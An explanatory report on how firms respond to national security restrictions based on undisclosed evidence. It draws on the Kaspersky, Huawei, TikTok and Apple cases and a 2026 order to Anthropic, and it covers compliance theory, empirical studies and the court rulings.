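# How firms respond to national security restrictions justified by undisclosed evidence

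## What undisclosed evidence is and how firms can respond to it

Governments sometimes cite national security when they ban a company's product, limit who may buy it, or order the company's owners to sell. Often they show the company only part of what they know. Undisclosed evidence is whatever a government relies on, or says it has, but does not show in full to the restricted firm or to the public. Some of it is classified evidence, which officials withhold under formal secrecy rules. Some is unclassified, but officials keep it to themselves or pass it on by word of mouth. The public record consists of the reasons and documents that the firm and the public can read.

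Three American cases dominate discussion of the subject.

Kaspersky Lab makes antivirus software, and its owners, its analysts and some of its servers are in Russia. On 13 September 2017 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) ordered federal agencies to find the software on their systems and, ninety days later, to remove it. Congress soon wrote a ban into law. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Kaspersky Lab, Inc. et al v. Department of Homeland Security et al* (2018), the stated risk included informal pressure on the company from the Russian government.

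Huawei is a telecommunications equipment maker based in Shenzhen. The US defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2019 barred federal agencies from buying its equipment. The Commerce Department restricted American exports to the company in May 2019, and the Federal Communications Commission cut off subsidies for its equipment that November. According to *Huawei and U.S. Law* (Mulligan and Linebaugh, 2021), senior officials argued that the Chinese government could force Huawei to share confidential information or build secret "backdoors", which Huawei denies.

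TikTok, the video app, belonged to ByteDance, a company with large operations in China. In August 2020, President Trump ordered ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business. In April 2024, Congress passed a law that barred app stores and hosting services from supporting TikTok after 19 January 2025 unless a sale went through. The government argued that China could collect the data of 170 million American users and covertly manipulate what they saw.

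In all three cases, the main ground for the restriction was public, and it was a prediction about what a foreign government might do with a company under its influence. Neither the Kaspersky ban nor the TikTok law depended on proof that the company had already done anything like this. Kaspersky Lab pointed out in its complaint that DHS officials had told Congress there was no conclusive evidence that it had ever facilitated a breach, but this didn't help. A clean record does little to rebut a prediction about the future, whether or not the firm can see the undisclosed evidence.

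### Four forms of withholding

A government may give a court a classified file that the judge can read and the firm cannot. Lawyers call this ex parte, in camera review. In the TikTok litigation, the Justice Department lodged classified material with the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, and gave TikTok a redacted version. Lawfare reported that TikTok's lawyers objected and proposed that the court appoint a special master, an outsider, to reduce the harm from evidence that only one side could see. In *TikTok Inc. and ByteDance Ltd. v. Merrick B. Garland* (2024), the court denied that request and accepted the file.

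A classified file can also sit in the record without any court relying on it, as happened in the TikTok case. The appeals judges wrote that they had decided on the public filings alone, and the justices did the same in the Supreme Court's *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025). But Congress held a series of classified briefings and hearings in the months before it passed the law, so legislators may have voted based on secret claims that TikTok had no chance to answer.

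Sometimes the government doesn't publish the order itself, so the company can read it but the public can't. Under Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016, the government can serve a company with a technical capability notice, which obliges it to maintain the technical ability to hand over users' data. Companies face criminal penalties for revealing that such a notice exists, according to JURIST's *UK withdraws Apple data access mandate amidst pressure from US* (2025). In February 2025 the Washington Post reported that Apple had received a notice aimed at its encrypted cloud storage. Apple went to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears such cases, and the Home Secretary asked the judges to keep even the names of the parties secret. The judges refused in *Apple Inc v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (Singh and Johnson, 2025), but this is only a short public summary of a fuller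 judgment that only the parties may read.

The US Commerce Department can send a company an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that it now needs a licence for certain exports. The chipmaker Nvidia received one on 26 August 2022 that covered sales of its A100 and H100 chips to China and Russia, with immediate effect. The public learned of it because Nvidia disclosed it in a securities filing (Mayer Brown, 2022). The law firm Lowenstein Sandler (2022) said at the time that the department rarely used such letters.

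Finally, officials may let the firm read the full order but give the reasons only orally or in general terms. The AI developer Anthropic received such an order on 12 June 2026. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the letter contained no specifics and that officials had conveyed their evidence only verbally.

Each form of secrecy hinders a different response. A sealed court file mostly hurts a firm's lawsuit. An unpublished order mostly hurts its lobbying, since the firm can't tell customers or friendly politicians what it is fighting. Five members of the US Congress wrote to the British tribunal seeking permission to discuss the reported Apple notice with Congress, and the judges answered that they had no power to grant it. Vague reasons hurt negotiation, because a firm that doesn't know the problem can't easily propose a fix.

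### Why governments withhold, and the objection

Governments usually withhold evidence to protect sources and methods. Disclosing an intelligence finding often reveals how an agency obtained it. If the agency quotes an intercepted message, the sender learns that the channel is no longer safe, and if it reveals a detail that only four people knew, all four come under suspicion.

A government can also withhold evidence because it contains hazardous technical detail, even if the evidence didn't come from spying. If the concern is a method for getting past a product's safeguards, a written explanation would also tell readers how to use it. This reason is weaker if the method is already common knowledge, which is roughly what Anthropic argued about the method in its case.

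Governments also want room for diplomacy, and keeping an order secret helps them avoid a public dispute with an ally like the one over Britain's demand to Apple. The Home Secretary's public arguments relied only on national security. But after the press reported the story, the US Director of National Intelligence wrote of her "grave concern", and President Trump compared the demand to something one hears about with China. In August 2025 the Director announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand for access to Americans' data. According to Privacy International's *PI Apple TCN Challenge*, the Financial Times reported that October that Britain had withdrawn the first notice and issued a second, aimed at British users.

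Secrecy also creates problems for the government, and officials sometimes decide against it. Sutherland and Dempsey (2025), in *Cybersecurity Risk From Kaspersky to TikTok*, explain why DHS used no classified material in its final decision on Kaspersky. DHS lawyers foresaw awkward questions about whether the company would have to see everything the acting secretary saw, whether the company's lawyer would need a one-day clearance, and whether a court would be comfortable reviewing a decision based on a secret file. So they gave Kaspersky the same binder of several hundred unclassified pages that they had given the acting secretary, and the company responded with a large package and an oral presentation. The acting secretary still confirmed the ban. Sutherland was the first chief counsel of the government's cybersecurity agency, so the account is sympathetic to the government, but it is still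 a counterexample to the idea that such bans need secret evidence.

The usual objection to withholding evidence is that the accused cannot rebut it. Justice Gorsuch raised this as a constitutional concern in his separate opinion in the TikTok case, quoting the 1959 decision *Greene v. McElroy* for the rule that the government must usually disclose its evidence to the person concerned "so that he has an opportunity to show that it is untrue". He added that there might be a way to handle classified evidence that preserved a similar opportunity. Sutherland and Dempsey make a practical argument that hearing from the company protects officials from mistakes, because it may understand its own product better than they do.

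The weight the objection deserves seems to depend on what the government is claiming. When the government predicts a foreign state's conduct, the firm has little special knowledge, and judges tend to defer to the prediction. TikTok contested the probability that China would demand its data, with most of the relevant material public, and lost. When the claim is technical, such as that software leaks or a safeguard fails, the firm may be best placed to show that it is wrong, so withholding the details does far more damage.

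### What firms can do

Seven kinds of response recur in these cases.

- Litigation is a court challenge to an order or to the law behind it. Kaspersky, Huawei and TikTok all sued, and the courts left the restrictions standing.
- Relocation means moving data, staff, legal domicile or operations to another country, while exit means leaving the market. TikTok's Project Texas was a relocation towards the government that distrusted it, since it would have put data storage in Texas, out of Chinese reach. TikTok also tried exit, for less than a day: it blocked American users on the evening of 18 January 2025 and began restoring service on the 19th, as the Congressional Research Service's *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025) recounts.
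- Lobbying is an attempt to change the minds of officials or legislators, directly or through users, customers and other governments. TikTok's chief executive met Trump at Mar-a-Lago shortly before the Supreme Court ruled. On 20 January, his first day back in office, Trump ordered the Justice Department not to enforce the law.
- Negotiation usually aims at a mitigation agreement, a set of safeguards that the firm accepts in place of a ban or forced sale. TikTok counted at least 14 meetings or calls with officials and nine written presentations. Its final draft, of August 2022, would have let the government shut the platform down in some circumstances. Officials still said no, partly because they did not trust ByteDance to keep its word and had no good way to check.
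- Partial compliance is obeying the letter of a restriction, or part of it, while keeping as much of the restricted business as possible. Apple withdrew its strongest encryption for cloud storage from British users and kept selling them everything else.
- Full compliance is stopping what the order covers and nothing more. Apple and Google stopped offering TikTok for download in the United States when the law took effect; the penalty for a store that carried on could reach $5,000 for each user.
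- Overcompliance is stopping more than the order requires, usually because its limits are unclear or hard to apply. The June 2026 order to Anthropic covered foreign nationals, and Anthropic cut off every customer.

These labels can be hard to apply. The Record's *Apple launches new legal challenge against UK over iCloud access* describes the encryption withdrawal as having "effectively complied" with the notice, while Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple’s appeal against Home Office backdoor* says Apple withdrew the feature "rather than comply". Both descriptions are defensible. Without the feature, Apple can again open British users' stored data when it receives a warrant, but according to press reports the first notice also covered users in other countries, whom the withdrawal did not affect. Partial compliance is probably the right label, though nobody outside the dispute can be sure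 without the text of the notice, which is unpublished.

Firms also combine responses, which makes it hard to say which one worked. TikTok sued over the 2020 sale order, then joined the government in asking the court to pause the case for negotiations. It voluntarily adopted some of the safeguards it had proposed, sued again over the 2024 law, and lobbied the incoming president while that case was pending. Apple withdrew its feature while litigating. The tribunal dismissed its first case because of a "change in circumstances" after the reported switch of notices, and Apple later brought another. The lawsuit and the anger in Washington may each have helped change the British government's position, but the public record doesn't show how much either mattered.

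### Training halts

A training halt is an order to stop training an AI model, or not to start. In June 2026, Anthropic received a different kind of order, about who could use a finished model, which the Commerce Department had lifted by 1 July (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*). None of the cases above is a training halt, so they are analogies that could fail in several ways.

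Anyone can check whether an app is in a store, but AI training happens inside data centres, and outsiders need some kind of access to know whether it has stopped. Officials restricted Kaspersky, Huawei and TikTok because a foreign government might pressure them, whereas a US government order to an American AI developer would more likely rest on a claim about what its model could do. Firms are best able to contest technical claims like this. A company that loses one market can usually keep selling the same product elsewhere, but a developer ordered to halt training has no finished product to sell and loses time to any rival that is still training. Some of these differences would make defiance easier and others would make it more tempting or more justified, so lessons from the TikTok case can't be applied without adjustment.

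### The kinds of evidence and their weaknesses

What anyone knows about firms' reactions to secrecy comes from a mixture of sources.

- Theories of deterrence and of procedural justice (the perceived fairness of how someone made a decision, as distinct from whether the outcome was favourable) predict a direction for the effect of secrecy but not its size.
- Surveys and experiments can isolate secrecy as a cause, but they mostly test individuals with little at stake, and a company board is a different animal.
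- Court records set out both sides' arguments in detail, but only for firms that chose to sue.
- Securities filings expose a company to liability if they are false, but managers write them for investors and seldom explain their motives.
- Statistical studies of export controls measure what happened to trade or sales after a restriction, but they struggle to separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of the restriction.
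- Statements by firms, and by current or former officials, come from people with a side in the dispute.
- Press reports are often the only source on a secret order, and they tend to rest on people whom the reporters do not name.

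## Why secrecy might change compliance: theory, surveys and experiments

A firm that receives an order based on undisclosed evidence usually knows what it has to do and the consequences of refusing, but it doesn't know whether the order is justified. How much this affects compliance depends on why firms obey orders, and theorists disagree about that.

### Three accounts of why firms obey

Deterrence theory assumes that firms care only about money. *General Deterrence and Corporate Environmental Behavior* (Thornton, Gunningham and Kagan, 2005) describes firms in this theory as "amoral calculators" that invest in compliance only when they fear imminent penalties larger than the cost of obeying. The quality of the government's reasons doesn't affect this calculation, so a firm that sees no evidence should behave exactly like one that sees all of it, provided the penalty and the chance of getting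 caught are the same. Secrecy can still have an indirect effect if it leaves the limits of an order unclear, because firms may then overcomply to be safe.

The psychologist Tom Tyler gives procedural justice a much bigger role. He argues that people obey the law largely because they think the authorities behind it are legitimate, and that they judge legitimacy more by how officials reach a decision than by whether it goes their way. *Examining Procedural Justice and Legitimacy in Corporate Offending and Beyond-Compliance Behavior* (Rorie, Simpson and colleagues, 2018) lists the six things people look at: voice (whether they could put their side), consistency (whether officials treat like cases alike), impartiality (whether officials are unbiased), accuracy (whether the decision rests on good information and an open procedure), correctability (whether somebody else can correct a mistake) and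 ethicality (whether officials treat them with respect).

Undisclosed evidence damages some of these more than others. Accuracy suffers most, because the firm can't inspect the information. Voice becomes mostly a formality, because the firm can still write letters and attend meetings but has to guess which point to answer. Correctability depends on the courts. A judge who reads the file ex parte can catch an error, but without help from the firm, which is the party most likely to notice it. Respect needn't suffer, since officials can be courteous while withholding every document. Tyler's theory predicts that unexplained orders reduce willing compliance. The firm may still obey, but more grudgingly, and the government will have to monitor it more closely.

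*Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), by the economist Albert Hirschman, examines how people respond when an organisation they depend on gets worse. They can leave (exit) or complain (voice). Loyalty, meaning attachment to the organisation, makes them slower to leave and more willing to complain. Hirschman argued that easy exit tends to weaken voice, because the people who would complain most effectively leave instead. But a complaint is more effective if the person making it could credibly threaten to leave.

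Hirschman wrote mostly about customers, members and citizens, so his ideas of exit and voice apply only loosely to a firm under a security order. Exit here means relocating or leaving the market, and voice means suing, lobbying or negotiating. Secrecy makes voice less effective, so it should make firms that can leave easily more likely to do so. A firm that would be ruined by leaving has to fight the order at a disadvantage, obey it, or try partial compliance.

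### A simple model of willing compliance

Deterrence and belief in the order's merits fit into one inequality. A firm complies willingly when

C < qF + pH

Here C is the cost of obeying, q is the chance that the government catches the firm disobeying, and F is the penalty. The probability the firm assigns to the order being well founded is p, and H is the harm the firm itself would suffer if it ignored a well-founded order. For example, if a company's software does contain a dangerous flaw, H includes the customers and lawsuits it would lose when the flaw came to light. Pure deterrence theory is the special case without the pH term.

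A firm that can't see the evidence has to estimate p from the government's record. In this invented example, an order would be justified in half of the situations in which a government might issue one. The government issues an order in 90% of the situations where it is justified and 30% of those where it isn't. Out of 100 situations, this produces 45 well-founded orders and 15 unfounded ones. A firm that receives an order and knows nothing else should put p at 45/60, or 0.75. Let C be 300, qF 200 and H 150, in millions of dollars. The right-hand side is 200 + 0.75 × 150 = 312.5, which is more than 300, so the firm complies.

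Suppose the government is more careless and issues orders in 60% of the unjustified cases. It then issues 45 well-founded orders and 30 unfounded ones, so p falls to 0.6, the right-hand side falls to 290, and the firm refuses. The firm refuses because of what the government does in other cases, even if the penalty and the evidence behind this particular order are the same as before. With these numbers, the tipping point is p = 2/3, which corresponds to issuing orders in 45% of the unjustified cases.

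The firm may also take the secrecy itself as a sign that an order is unfounded. Suppose the careful government shows its evidence for half of its well-founded orders but for none of its unfounded ones, because it has nothing worth showing for those. The orders that arrive without evidence then include 22.5 well-founded and 15 unfounded ones per 100 situations, so p is 0.6 again and the firm refuses. This inference fails if governments withhold evidence for reasons unrelated to its strength, such as protecting a source, and a firm usually can't tell whether its government does so.

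| Situation (invented numbers) | p | qF + pH | Complies when C = 300? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful government, always secretive | 0.75 | 312.5 | Yes |
| Careless government, always secretive | 0.6 | 290 | No |
| Careful government, secretive more often when its case is weak | 0.6 | 290 | No |
| Firm sees the evidence and finds it convincing | 1 | 350 | Yes |
| Firm sees the evidence and finds it worthless | 0 | 200 | No |

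In this model, disclosure isn't always in the government's interest. If the careful government always keeps its evidence secret, firms obey all 60 of its orders, including the 15 unfounded ones. If it always showed its evidence, they would obey only the 45 good orders. Firms obey none of the careless government's 75 orders when it keeps its evidence secret, but would obey 45 if it disclosed the evidence. So the model doesn't support a general claim that secrecy reduces compliance. A government with a good reputation can use up some of it to get firms to obey unexplained orders.

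A firm's belief about the evidence changes its decision only if C lies between qF and qF + H, which is between 200 and 350 here. If the penalty is large enough, the firm will comply whatever it thinks of the evidence. Given the fines that the TikTok law threatened, an app store that expected enforcement would probably have complied regardless of its view of the classified file.

Belief also matters little if H is small. In the Kaspersky, Huawei and TikTok cases, most of the harm officials feared would have fallen on users and the US government, so even a firm that privately thought the officials were right would have had only a limited selfish reason to obey. A firm that can test the government's claim itself doesn't have to guess p from the government's record.

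The inequality leaves out any sense of duty. A term D, added on the right, could represent the discomfort managers feel at defying a legitimate authority. In these terms, Tyler claims that D shrinks when officials won't explain their decisions. In the example with the careless government, the right side is short by 10, so any D above 10 would make the firm comply.

### Evidence on penalties

None of the studies below examines how a large firm responds to a classified finding. Most cover smaller organisations that could find out what the rules required, and often what an inspector thought was wrong. So they are better evidence about the separate terms of the inequality than about secrecy itself.

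The evidence that qF is the main driver of compliance is weaker than one might expect. *Testing an Expected Utility Model of Corporate Deterrence* (Braithwaite and Makkai, 1991) compared interviews with 410 chief executives of Australian nursing homes against the homes' official compliance records. It found partial support for the idea that executives who expect detection comply more, but no support for an effect of the certainty or severity of punishment.

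Thornton and colleagues got a similar result from American industry. They picked eight serious penalties that the Environmental Protection Agency had announced in 2000, then telephoned the person responsible for environmental compliance at each of 233 facilities in the same industries and states. Only 42% recognised the penalty case from their own industry. Among those willing to guess the size of the fine, 68% underestimated it by a factor of about ten. Yet 63% said that hearing about a penalty elsewhere had at some point led them to review or change something.

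The regression only partly supported deterrence theory, which predicts that facilities that see more risk are more likely to act. Neither the perceived chance of being caught and fined nor the expected size of the fine made a difference, but each extra percentage point of perceived risk that penalties could close the plant raised the odds of having acted by about 7%. That result was not statistically significant without electroplating shops, which are mostly small. Thornton and colleagues concluded that news of penalties mainly reminds firms that already mean to comply and reassures them that their competitors aren't getting away with cheating. Firms reported their own actions and were asked whether they had ever responded, so the results don't measure compliance with any particular order.

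Closure is the closest thing in these data to a national security ban, which can end a firm's business in a whole market. Firm size seems to affect how firms see the threat, though. *Motivating Management* (Gunningham, Thornton and Kagan, 2004) draws on long interviews at 34 electroplating and chemical companies in Washington state and Ohio. Ninety percent of the electroplaters thought fines and jail were a powerful motive for their industry, and 60% thought their only choices were to comply or close. Six of the nine large chemical companies said that fines had no important effect on them. "It's the publicity that's the concern," one manager explained. Most companies that fight security orders look more like the large chemical firms, so their F should probably include reputational damage, which an accusation can cause even if nobody outside the government can check it.

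The same interviews suggest one way secrecy could weaken deterrence. Most of the electroplaters said they seldom changed anything after hearing of another company's punishment, partly because the news reached them second or third hand, without enough reliable detail to show what they should do differently. A secret finding against one firm might frighten the rest of the industry, but the other firms presumably wouldn't learn what to fix.

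### Evidence on fairness and duty

Makkai and Braithwaite (1996), in *Procedural Justice and Regulatory Compliance*, ran what they described as the first quantitative test of procedural justice on organisations instead of individuals. In 1987 the Australian government had taken over the inspection of nursing homes and introduced 31 new standards. Inspectors visited each home for about six and a half hours, rated it on every standard, and discussed the ratings with the staff. The researchers used two rounds of inspections, mostly 18 to 20 months apart, to test whether homes improved more if their directors thought the process was fair. Of the 341 homes inspected twice, 192 had enough data for the main analysis.

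Overall fairness did not predict improvement, but the estimate is too imprecise to show that there is no relationship. Each extra point on a ten-point fairness scale was associated with meeting 0.15 more standards (standard error 0.20). A rough 95% interval runs from 0.24 fewer standards per point to 0.54 more, so moving from the bottom of the scale to the top could plausibly mean meeting anywhere from two fewer standards to five more. Perceived deterrence did not predict improvement either (0.01, standard error 0.02), but inspectors' use of praise did.

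The researchers also tested the components of fairness separately, and only control was significant. Control meant whether directors felt that inspectors had listened to them and that what they said had influenced the ratings. This may be the most relevant component for secrecy, because a firm can hardly influence a finding it can't see. An inspector from New Jersey told the researchers that American homes rarely appealed against a ban on new admissions because it ended as soon as they fixed the problem, and "because they control their destiny, they don't challenge it". A firm that doesn't know what the problem is can't end a restriction by fixing it.

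There are two reasons for caution about the result on control. Directors answered the fairness questions after the second inspection, so a good inspection result may have made them feel listened to. These inspections were also among the least secret forms of regulation. Directors agreed with inspectors on an average of 28.5 of the 31 ratings, so there was little unexplained disagreement that could add to a sense of unfairness.

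The study also shows why surveys of managers' opinions can mislead. Directors' sense of fairness correlated quite strongly (0.54) with their satisfaction with the inspection regime but didn't reliably predict what their homes did. Executives' anger about secrecy would therefore be poor evidence, on its own, that their companies will disobey.

Rorie and colleagues studied intentions, using invented scenarios with randomly varied details. They invited thousands of American environmental professionals to take part, and about 12% responded. Respondents rated how likely they would be to act as the manager in the scenario did, for example by ignoring an agency's compliance order, mislabelling hazardous waste, or releasing a toxic substance far above the permitted level. The researchers also asked how much respondents valued fair procedures, and whether people should obey the law even when it conflicts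 with their own sense of right.

Ignoring a direct order is the scenario most like defying a security restriction, and it was the only one in which these beliefs mattered. Respondents who felt bound by laws they disagreed with were clearly less willing to ignore the order (a standardised coefficient of −1.18). Those who believed that blameless people should be free from government intervention were also less willing, but this was the only significant result from testing four fairness items in each of three scenarios, and it could easily be luck. The perceived chance of formal punishment made essentially no difference to ignoring the order, while respondents were more willing to ignore it if a supervisor asked them to. Rorie and colleagues measured what people value but not how an agency had treated them, and no version of the scenario varied whether the agency gave its reasons.

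Stronger support for procedural justice comes from inside multinational companies. Kim and Mauborgne (1993), in *Procedural Justice, Attitudes, and Subsidiary Top Management Compliance*, collected data in two stages from the top managers of subsidiaries. Managers who thought head office's strategic decision-making was fair complied more with its decisions. Secrecy takes away most of what Kim and Mauborgne count as a fair process. *A Procedural Justice Model of Strategic Decision-Making* (1995) lists five parts: the subsidiary's ability to challenge and refute head office's views, a full account of the final decision, two-way communication, knowledge of local conditions, and consistent procedures.

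Because the five parts come as a package, it is hard to tell how much the explanation alone contributes. A head office also has the same owners as its subsidiaries and can promote or dismiss their managers, which a government can't do. The finding might apply best to effort beyond the minimum. A later analysis of 119 subsidiary managers, *Procedural Justice and Managers In-Role and Extra-Role Behavior*, supported the idea that fair treatment builds commitment, which leads managers to do more than their job requires. A government needs this kind of effort when it wants a company to volunteer information or look for further flaws, and penalties are poorly suited to producing it.

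*Motivation for Compliance with Environmental Regulations* (Winter and May, 2001) also found a role for duty among regulated businesses. A sense of obligation and social pressure influenced Danish farmers' compliance as much as calculation did, and coercion by inspectors could backfire. Awareness of the rules was also critical. This is a simpler reason to worry about vague orders, because people who don't know what a rule requires are likely to break it by accident.

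People seem to feel some of this duty even when nobody explains the rule. In *Why people follow rules*, Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo (2025) ran online experiments with 14,034 people. In the basic task, participants moved a circle across a screen while their earnings fell with time, and were told that the rule was to wait at a red light. Nobody enforced the rule and breaking it hurt no one, so both qF and pH in the inequality were zero. Obeying it cost people about half of their possible earnings, yet between 55% and 70% of participants waited.

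This result counts against the view that unexplained orders lose most of their force, but it probably overstates how readily a company would comply. The stakes were small and the participants acted alone. When the researchers first asked participants questions about how the payments worked, which made the cost of waiting harder to miss, 58% waited, compared with 70% without the questions. A company facing an expensive order has finance staff and lawyers to ask such questions. Gächter and colleagues also found that rule-breaking was contagious but remained moderate. A firm's sense of duty may weaken if it sees rivals ignoring similar orders.

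### Experiments on giving reasons

Experiments that vary the reasons given for a rule come closest to testing the effect of secrecy. In *Giving Reasons as a Means to Enhance Compliance with Legal Norms* (2022), Lewinsohn-Zamir, Zamir and Katz gave people hypothetical situations involving legal rules. Good reasons made people more inclined to comply than no reasons did, but questionable reasons didn't necessarily help. This roughly fits the p term, since a reason should change behaviour only to the extent that it makes the order look better founded. It also means that a government can't recover much goodwill by offering a vague or weak explanation in place of the evidence. The experiments measured only what individuals said they would do about hypothetical rules, whereas real orders are harder to obey.

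In a more recent experiment that had people do real work, stating a policy's purpose made no detectable difference to compliance. *Policy alone is probably not the solution* (Nahar, Omar and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment, which took place in a graduate course where most students had some experience as software engineers or data scientists. The students had to write explanations of a medical AI system for its users, a task designed to take about eight hours, and to follow a policy on what the explanations should contain. The researchers randomly gave each of 124 students one of six versions of the policy. Some versions said the policy existed to preserve people's dignity, others said it existed to help people work effectively with AI, and the rest gave no purpose.

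The next semester, the researchers gave another 70 students a single version of the policy and graded them on whether they followed it. Compliance rose on almost every requirement. This comparison wasn't randomised, but the one requirement the researchers dropped from this version didn't improve, which suggests the grading raised compliance.

The experiment is good evidence that a bare statement of purpose adds little to compliance. Giving students a reason had no effect, while enforcement had a large one, which appears to support deterrence. The experiment is much weaker evidence about what would happen if officials disclosed their evidence, because the students were told briefly what the policy was for but were not shown that ignoring it would hurt patients. Many also seem to have failed because they didn't know how to write for patients, which no reason would have fixed. Even with grades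 at stake, only 47% gave users a proper way to report misuse or harm.

Having to give reasons may also change which orders a government issues. Writing about judges, Katz and Zamir (2025), in *Law, Justice and Reason‐Giving*, describe the common expectation that people think more carefully and follow the law more closely when they have to write down their reasons and answer for them afterwards. If the same is true of security officials, secrecy does harm that surveys of firms would not measure. Officials who never have to show their evidence will issue more unfounded orders, firms will eventually notice, and p will fall for all firms, including those that receive well-founded orders. This is the step from 30% to 60% in the worked example. In camera review by a judge could prevent some of this harm, although firms would have to believe that the review was serious.

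### Exit and the choice of samples

These studies don't really test Hirschman's argument, because they mostly cover organisations that would find it very hard to leave, such as nursing homes and Danish farms. Organisations that can't leave have more reason to put up with a regulator they consider unfair, or to learn to work with it, so these samples may overstate how much an internationally mobile company would tolerate. A software company can move abroad, at some expense. It may respond to an unexplained order that way without ever openly refusing to comply, and a study that only counts violations would record it as compliant.

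## What court records show about suing over secret evidence

Companies that neither leave nor quietly obey often sue, and lawsuits produce a fuller record than any other response. In the United States, firms have usually lost. In the best-known defeats, those of Kaspersky, Huawei, TikTok and China Telecom, judges upheld the restrictions without relying on classified evidence, so the firms' inability to rebut evidence they couldn't read doesn't seem to explain these losses. The firms that gained something mostly did so by arguing that the government had given inadequate reasons or had denied them a hearing.

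### Kaspersky's two lawsuits

Kaspersky Lab sued twice. On 18 December 2017 it challenged the DHS directive under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets judges set aside an agency decision that is "arbitrary and capricious", meaning unreasonable or badly explained. On 12 February 2018 it challenged the ban Congress had passed, which covered more products and more agencies. It argued that this ban was an unconstitutional bill of attainder, meaning a law that punishes a named target without a trial.

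The judge in the suit against the directive never examined the department's evidence, which government lawyers had deliberately kept unclassified. She held that the company lacked standing (the right to bring the case) because the statute would keep its software off government computers even if she struck down the directive. When Congress copies an agency's restriction into law, a court can dispose of a challenge to the agency's action without reviewing the agency's evidence.

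On the remaining claim, attainder, the government conceded that the law singled out Kaspersky, so the judges only had to decide whether it was a punishment. Judge Tatel (2018) explained in *Kaspersky Lab, Inc. v. United States Department of Homeland Security* that courts ask whether the burden resembles historical punishments such as banishment, whether it reasonably serves a purpose other than punishment, and whether the legislative record shows an intent to punish. The purpose test usually matters most. If the burden is wildly out of proportion to the stated purpose, judges may infer that the purpose is a pretext.

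The evidence that the ban had a genuine purpose came from public hearings. Six intelligence agency heads told a Senate committee that they wouldn't install Kaspersky software on their own computers. A DHS official testified that some company officials had ties to Russian intelligence, that Russian law let the security services compel the company's help, and that antivirus software has deep access to any computer it protects. Kaspersky proposed milder alternatives, including an expiry date for the ban or a condition that the company stop operating in Russia. Judge Tatel answered that each would either protect the government less or hurt the company about as much.

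The appeals court ruled on 30 November 2018, less than a year after the first complaint. At this stage of a case, judges assume that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so the government won without having to disprove Kaspersky's account of itself. Tatel accepted that Congress couldn't be sure the software would have caused harm, but he thought Congress could act on a serious risk without waiting for proof.

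### Huawei's two lawsuits

A federal law known as section 889 barred agencies from buying Huawei equipment and from contracting with firms that use it. Huawei sued in a federal court in Texas in March 2019. It argued that section 889 was a bill of attainder, that Congress had denied it due process (fair procedure before the government takes something away), and that Congress had taken over the work of the courts and the president. Judge Amos Mazzant rejected all three claims in February 2020, relying heavily on the Kaspersky decision. He reasoned that Congress had decided how to spend federal money and that Huawei could still sell to everyone else.

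Huawei's case against the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) came closer to the question of secret evidence. The FCC distributes about $8 billion a year in subsidies for telephone and internet service. In November 2019 it barred recipients from spending this money on equipment from any company it designated a national security threat. In the same order it made an "initial designation" of Huawei and another Chinese manufacturer, ZTE. *Huawei Technologies USA v. Federal Communications Commission* (Duncan, 2021) states that the FCC based those designations on the public comments it had gathered and on "additional classified information".

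The FCC used secret evidence against Huawei, but the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that heard the case, never reviewed it. The judges dismissed Huawei's challenge to the initial designation as unripe (premature) because the designation was only a proposal until the FCC confirmed it. The FCC had confirmed it by the time they ruled, but Huawei had contested that decision in a separate petition, which the court had put on hold. The June 2021 ruling upheld the general rule but did not decide whether the evidence against Huawei, secret or public, was good enough.

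Huawei argued that it deserved a hearing before the FCC made even an initial designation. It had submitted undisputed testimony that the mere threat of designation had caused "huge financial losses" and job cuts. Judge Duncan replied that the initial designation was how the FCC gave Huawei a hearing, and that until the final decision Huawei could lose only its reputation, which the Constitution doesn't protect by itself. A firm can evidently suffer much of the damage before it has a decision that a court will review.

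Huawei also argued that the FCC should judge equipment by its design, perhaps by testing it, instead of banning everything from one manufacturer. The FCC answered that testing would do little about equipment that a foreign state had deliberately compromised, and that a ban on whole companies was easier to enforce. The judges found this reasonable, even assuming that Huawei's approach might have worked better. They also let the FCC weigh costs of up to $960 million against benefits that it could barely quantify, such as preventing attacks on communications networks.

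In one part of the ruling, the judges relied on the *Chevron* doctrine to defer to the FCC's reading of its own legal powers. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in 2024, so a court today would have to interpret the statute for itself. This might help a firm that argues an agency has exceeded its powers, but it wouldn't change how judges treat predictions about security.

### What the courts did with TikTok's classified file

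Classified evidence was not the reason the courts upheld the TikTok law, although much of the government's evidence rested on classified information, according to Lawfare. TikTok complained in its *Petitioners' Emergency Motion for Injunction* (2024) that the government's defence had relied on "significant ex parte submissions".

Yet the D.C. Circuit and the Supreme Court both decided on the public filings alone. The D.C. Circuit opinions by Ginsburg and Srinivasan (2024) discuss the classified file only in a few lines at the end, and six weeks later the Supreme Court said in a footnote that it did not rely on the file.

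The substantial public record included sworn statements by intelligence officials, Chinese laws that oblige companies to help the security services, and a history of Chinese hacking, including the theft of 147 million Americans' financial data. TikTok itself supplied some of the evidence most useful to the government. To show that a sale was unworkable, its witnesses described the American app as "highly integrated" with ByteDance, which was close to what the government needed to prove.

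TikTok mainly argued that the law violated freedom of speech. The D.C. Circuit assumed that the law had to pass strict scrutiny, the most demanding constitutional test, which requires a restriction to be the least restrictive way to serve a compelling purpose. The Supreme Court applied a less demanding test and relied only on the danger to users' data, leaving aside the government's argument about covert manipulation of videos. TikTok told the Court that China was unlikely to demand the data because it had better ways to get it. The Court replied that it owed "substantial deference" to Congress's predictions. The D.C. Circuit had also rejected a bill-of-attainder claim, repeatedly citing Kaspersky's case. It held that a forced sale was not a confiscation and that TikTok could return to the market whenever it found an acceptable buyer.

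Even public evidence can't always be tested, because an intelligence official can swear to a conclusion in an open court filing while the basis for it stays classified. For example, the government reported that ByteDance and TikTok's global business had censored content outside China at Beijing's request. TikTok could read this claim and deny it, but an outsider can't tell how much of the supporting evidence was redacted. The courts didn't rely on the classified file, but they did rely partly on the word of people who had seen it.

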